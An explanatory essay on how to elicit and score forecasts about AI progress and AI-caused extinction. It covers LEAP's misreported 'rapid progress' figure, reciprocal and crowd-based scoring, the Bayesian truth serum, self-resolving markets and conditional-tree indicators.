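- Some forecasts are broad judgements. LEAP asks whether AI's impact by 2040 will be more like that of electricity or of agriculture, and well-informed people may still disagree about that in 2040.

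Extinction also gives forecasters a reason to understate its probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024) compares this to a manager asking employees how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and paying them for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay them, so their best answer is always zero. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has probability q, reports p, and receives a score only if humanity survives. The expected Brier penalty is (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes.

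*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes adding "intersubjective" scores, which measure how well forecasters predict other people's judgements. Organisers can calculate these scores long before the event. LEAP's question about "rapid progress" uses this idea, and the dispute over that question shows how easily people can misread the answers.

### What the 23% meant

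In its first round, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported as a probability.

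Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. titotal, a blogger on the same forum, then explained it by separating three questions:

- **Progress:** What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- **Verdict:** What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- **Share:** What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the share question, described it in a footnote as the verdict question, and reported the result as an answer to the progress question.

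In titotal's example, someone thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think that the panel's verdict has a 90% chance of being "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their answer to the verdict question should be

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36%.

The gap would remain even if the panel didn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel has a 10% chance of error in each direction, the answer is still 28%, because random errors push low probabilities upwards.

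The share question adds another complication. Suppose the same person expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. They don't expect any share in between, so their best answer depends on the scoring rule:

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | **16.1** |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | **868** | 24.8 |

(Bold marks the best score.)

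Squared error rewards the mean, 36%, while absolute error rewards the median, which here is the more likely share. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20% whether someone gave rapid progress a 1% chance or a 49% chance, and 90% if they gave it more than 50%.

According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, so this person should answer 36%. Reporting their actual belief, 23%, isn't the best strategy under either rule.

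The same problem affects anyone trying to infer a forecaster's belief from the published figure. Under squared error, a forecaster who answers 23% and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If the forecaster instead expects 90% of the panel to report rapid progress when it has happened and 20% to report it when it hasn't, the same answer implies a belief of about 4%, since (23 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.043. If the forecaster expects only 60% of the panel to recognise rapid progress and nobody to report it wrongly, the answer implies 38%.

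Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The text of the question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat the question itself at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread it. The average of 23% may therefore combine answers to all three questions.

### Why LEAP asked about the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording but defended its decision to ask about the panel. The institute can count the panel's votes, but it could not score a direct question about progress because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

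Ezra Karger of the institute gave a second reason. A panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about what everyone else will say, and the institute can reward that panellist for getting it right.

titotal replied that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from Bob's view of the panel. A 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict could come from someone who trusts the panel but is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random.

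Karger also said that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this, but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that people often quote single figures from long reports.

As a replacement, titotal suggests asking for three things:

- the chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress
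- the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if the forecaster personally thinks, in 2030, that progress was rapid, and likewise for the other scenarios.

titotal says that the institute could score the last two. The third has a loophole, however. A forecaster who predicted the votes badly could avoid a poor score by denying that progress had been rapid. The institute could prevent this by recording each forecaster's own verdict before it publishes the votes.

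The first item would be useful even without a score, because the Forecasting Research Institute can track how the answers change. For example, it has twice asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters who answered both times, and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts.

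LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because forecasters estimate the probability of a panel majority instead of estimating a share. But their answers still depend on what they think of the panel.

### Predicting another team's forecasts

Organisers of a survey today can wait for a panel to vote on AI progress in 2030, but they cannot wait until 2100. They can instead score forecasts immediately by comparing them with other people's forecasts.

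The simplest method is to reward people for giving the same answer. Lehmann describes a computer game from 2004 in which two players label the same picture and earn points if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore discourages people from using what only they know.

Reciprocal scoring tries to reduce this problem by using teams of good forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out as follows:

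1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Members of each team share information and make individual forecasts.
3. The organisers find each team's median forecast.
4. They pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast was to the other team's median.

Forecasters do best by answering honestly if they believe that the other team will work hard and that careful work will lead both teams to roughly the same answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all lazily say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, no one would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the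 work, they can win only by doing it too.

Private information is still a weakness. Karger and colleagues suggest making the teams large. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with public information that is hard to find, but not with confidential results from an AI company, which everyone on the other team may lack for the same reason, so an employee who has seen such results would score better by ignoring them.

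The best evidence for reciprocal scoring is a randomised trial with 1,284 people. They forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The organisers told one group that they would compare its forecasts with the outcomes, another that they would compare them with superforecasters' forecasts, and a third that nobody would score them. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, where lower is better:

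| Group | Middle estimates only | All five quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the middle estimates, scoring people against superforecasters worked as well as scoring them on outcomes, but it worked slightly less well for the full set of quantiles. However, Lehmann points out that the trial did not use the two-team method. The participants were trying to match a separate group of experts, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. The trial also doesn't show that reciprocal scoring works for events decades away, about which superforecasters may know little.

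A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters. In summer 2020, they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid with and without each of 13 policies or policy combinations. The organisers asked them to imagine each policy starting immediately, with everything else unchanged. Otherwise, forecasters might have predicted more deaths under a mask mandate, because governments tend to impose mandates when many people are dying. A question about AI catastrophe during a pause in AI development needs the same instruction, because governments are more likely to order a pause after a frightening incident.

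The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, but they also shared an error. The forecasters' median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. If the other team's median was near 280,000, a forecaster who correctly said 379,000 would have earned less than one who said 280,000.

Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, typically by about 15%.

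### Scoring against the crowd's average

Witkowski and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from a combined forecast, which serves as the proxy. They use an "extremised" average, which moves the mean away from 50%:

combined forecast = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

where m is the mean. A mean of 70% becomes 84%. This adjustment tends to improve accuracy because forecasters often know different things, and a simple average understates how much they know between them.

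As with any proxy scored by squared error, honest reporting gives forecasters their best expected score only if the combined forecast is right on average. Witkowski and colleagues accept that the combined forecast will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the direction of the bias. This seems doubtful for AI, since someone who expects faster progress than the crowd does will have a clear view of which way the crowd is wrong.

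A test of scoring forecasters against the crowd's forecast used 98 questions from a geopolitical tournament and 426 forecasters. These scores predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes. The two methods performed most similarly when there were few questions, probably because a single yes-or-no outcome depends more on luck than the crowd's forecast does. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed many ways to identify good forecasters. Past accuracy was generally the best guide, followed by measures based on agreement with other forecasters, which did better than personality tests, reasoning tests and subject expertise.

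These results come from questions on which crowds did fairly well. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI's Olympiad gold shows what can happen when a crowd does badly. Suppose the organisers had used a crowd with that mean as the proxy:

| Forecast | Penalty against the crowd | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The crowd-based score would have favoured the much worse forecast. If the organisers had used it to choose whom to trust on later AI questions, they would have picked the people who shared the crowd's mistake.

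The extremising formula is also risky for forecasts of extinction. It turns a mean of 1% into 0.01%, so it would reward people for treating a small risk as almost nonexistent. A simple mean would be safer for these questions.

### Answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require people to agree with the majority. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Their main score is

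ln(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share),

using a geometric average. They earn a second score for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose a panel votes on whether AI progress has been rapid, and 30% say yes and 70% say no. If the average prediction was that 20% would say yes, everyone who said yes scores ln(30/20) = 0.41. If the average prediction was that 78% would say no, everyone who said no scores ln(70/78) = −0.11. The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than people expected.

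Honest answers have higher expected scores because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that progress was rapid will usually expect more people to agree than a sceptic would. They therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how many people share their answer. The proof assumes a large group whose members answer honestly, start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and differ only in the information they have received since. People who disagree about AI often start with very different assumptions, so the condition of shared starting beliefs may not hold.

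Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the truth serum made online survey answers more honest. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, including the truth serum, and found the evidence for them "limited and generally weak". Most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay. Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

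Even when the method works, it rewards panelists for reporting their beliefs honestly, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. If a misleading demonstration convinces most of the panel that AI can do scientific research alone, they can score well by honestly reporting that false belief.

### A market settled by its last forecaster

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never needs to learn the outcome:

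1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. If this is 5%, about 20 people take part on average.
3. The last forecast stands in for the outcome.
4. The organisers pay each earlier forecaster for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

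If the previous forecast was p₀, a forecaster says p and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r × ln(p / p₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the market ends at 60%, but loses 0.08 if it ends at 30%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a group can't make money by all giving the same answer.

The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and should therefore be the best informed. A forecaster near the end might be able to mislead the last one, so the last few get a flat fee. Earlier forecasters are unlikely to mislead the last one, because many people will add their own information after them.

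Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. They assume that forecasters are perfectly rational, that they start from the same beliefs, and that each forecaster's information is independent of the others' given the true answer. They say that related methods have been tested only a few times, with mixed results.

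AI forecasters often read the same reports, so their information is unlikely to be independent. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance, and a leaked test result doubles the odds, so the correct forecast becomes 18%. If five forecasters have all read the leak but each thinks the others know something different, they may each double the odds in turn. The forecast then rises to 78%, and the market pays them for moving it there.

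### Earlier signs of a distant outcome

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's long-run forecasts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, applied this to whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which earlier events would most change their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 resolvable questions.

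A useful indicator must be both reasonably likely and important. The researchers therefore measured each question's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their long-run forecast. They expressed it as the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions, along with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows some of the average ratings:

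| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, does AI unintentionally kill over a million people, without the world's response noticeably reducing the risk? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, do AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting or moving freely? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years until 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
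| Does an AI pass a particular Turing test before 2030? | Forecasting site | 0.27% |
| Does AI match human intelligence before 2040? | Forecasting site | 0.14% |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews in this comparison scored higher than all ten from the forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites. Even so, the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

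The superforecasters mostly found concrete harms informative, while a group of 11 experts preferred questions about whether researchers can make advanced AI safe. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, about a related project by the Forecasting Research Institute, found a similar split between people who were worried about AI and those who were sceptical. It also found that AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities would do little to resolve their disagreement. Most AI forecasts scored so far are about benchmarks, products and revenue, so they may be little help in judging who is right about extinction.

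### How much one sign could change a forecast

Both groups considered the question about money, voting and movement the most informative of those resolving by 2030. Experts gave the event a 37% chance on average. They put the chance of extinction at 16.8%, and said their estimate would be 1.9 times as high if the event happened.

These figures imply that the event has a 70% chance of happening if AI will later cause extinction, and a 30% chance if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of extinction after the event would be

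(0.70 × 0.168) / (0.70 × 0.168 + 0.30 × 0.832) = 32%.

If 2030 passes without the event, the chance falls to

(0.30 × 0.168) / (0.30 × 0.168 + 0.70 × 0.832) = 8%.

The two results differ by a factor of four, but a typical expert would learn much less from the answer than this suggests. Only five experts rated this question. Combining their separate averages implies that the answer would remove about 10% of the uncertainty, but when the researchers calculated the figure for each expert first, the average was 1.26%.

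The superforecasters' averages can't be combined, because together they imply a 0.5% chance that the event happens and extinction follows, twice the 0.25% they gave to extinction in total. This is mainly due to one superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Learning whether the event happens would remove 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven.

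Forecasters may also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chosen indicators. Seven of the superforecasters answered the extinction question again several months later. One went from 1% to 4.2%, another went from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other five gave the same answer as before. Both increases were larger than the average change that superforecasters expected from most of the indicators. The researchers suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios might explain them.

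The event could still provide some evidence about which group understands AI better. The superforecasters gave it a 16% chance, and the experts gave it 37%. If it happens, someone who trusted the two groups equally should put about 70% of their trust in the experts, since 37 / (37 + 16) = 0.70. If it doesn't happen, they should put about 57% in the superforecasters. These weights would be based on the groups' forecasts for 2030, so applying them to extinction would mean assuming that people who are right about AI in 2030 are also more likely to be right about 2100.

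The Forecasting Research Institute has posted the extinction question and four of the indicators on Metaculus. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also includes questions on the chance of extinction with and without each indicator, in a series that runs until 2100. Forecasters can earn ordinary scores on the indicators as they resolve. A forecaster who cares only about their score does best on the extinction question by entering the lowest probability the site allows.
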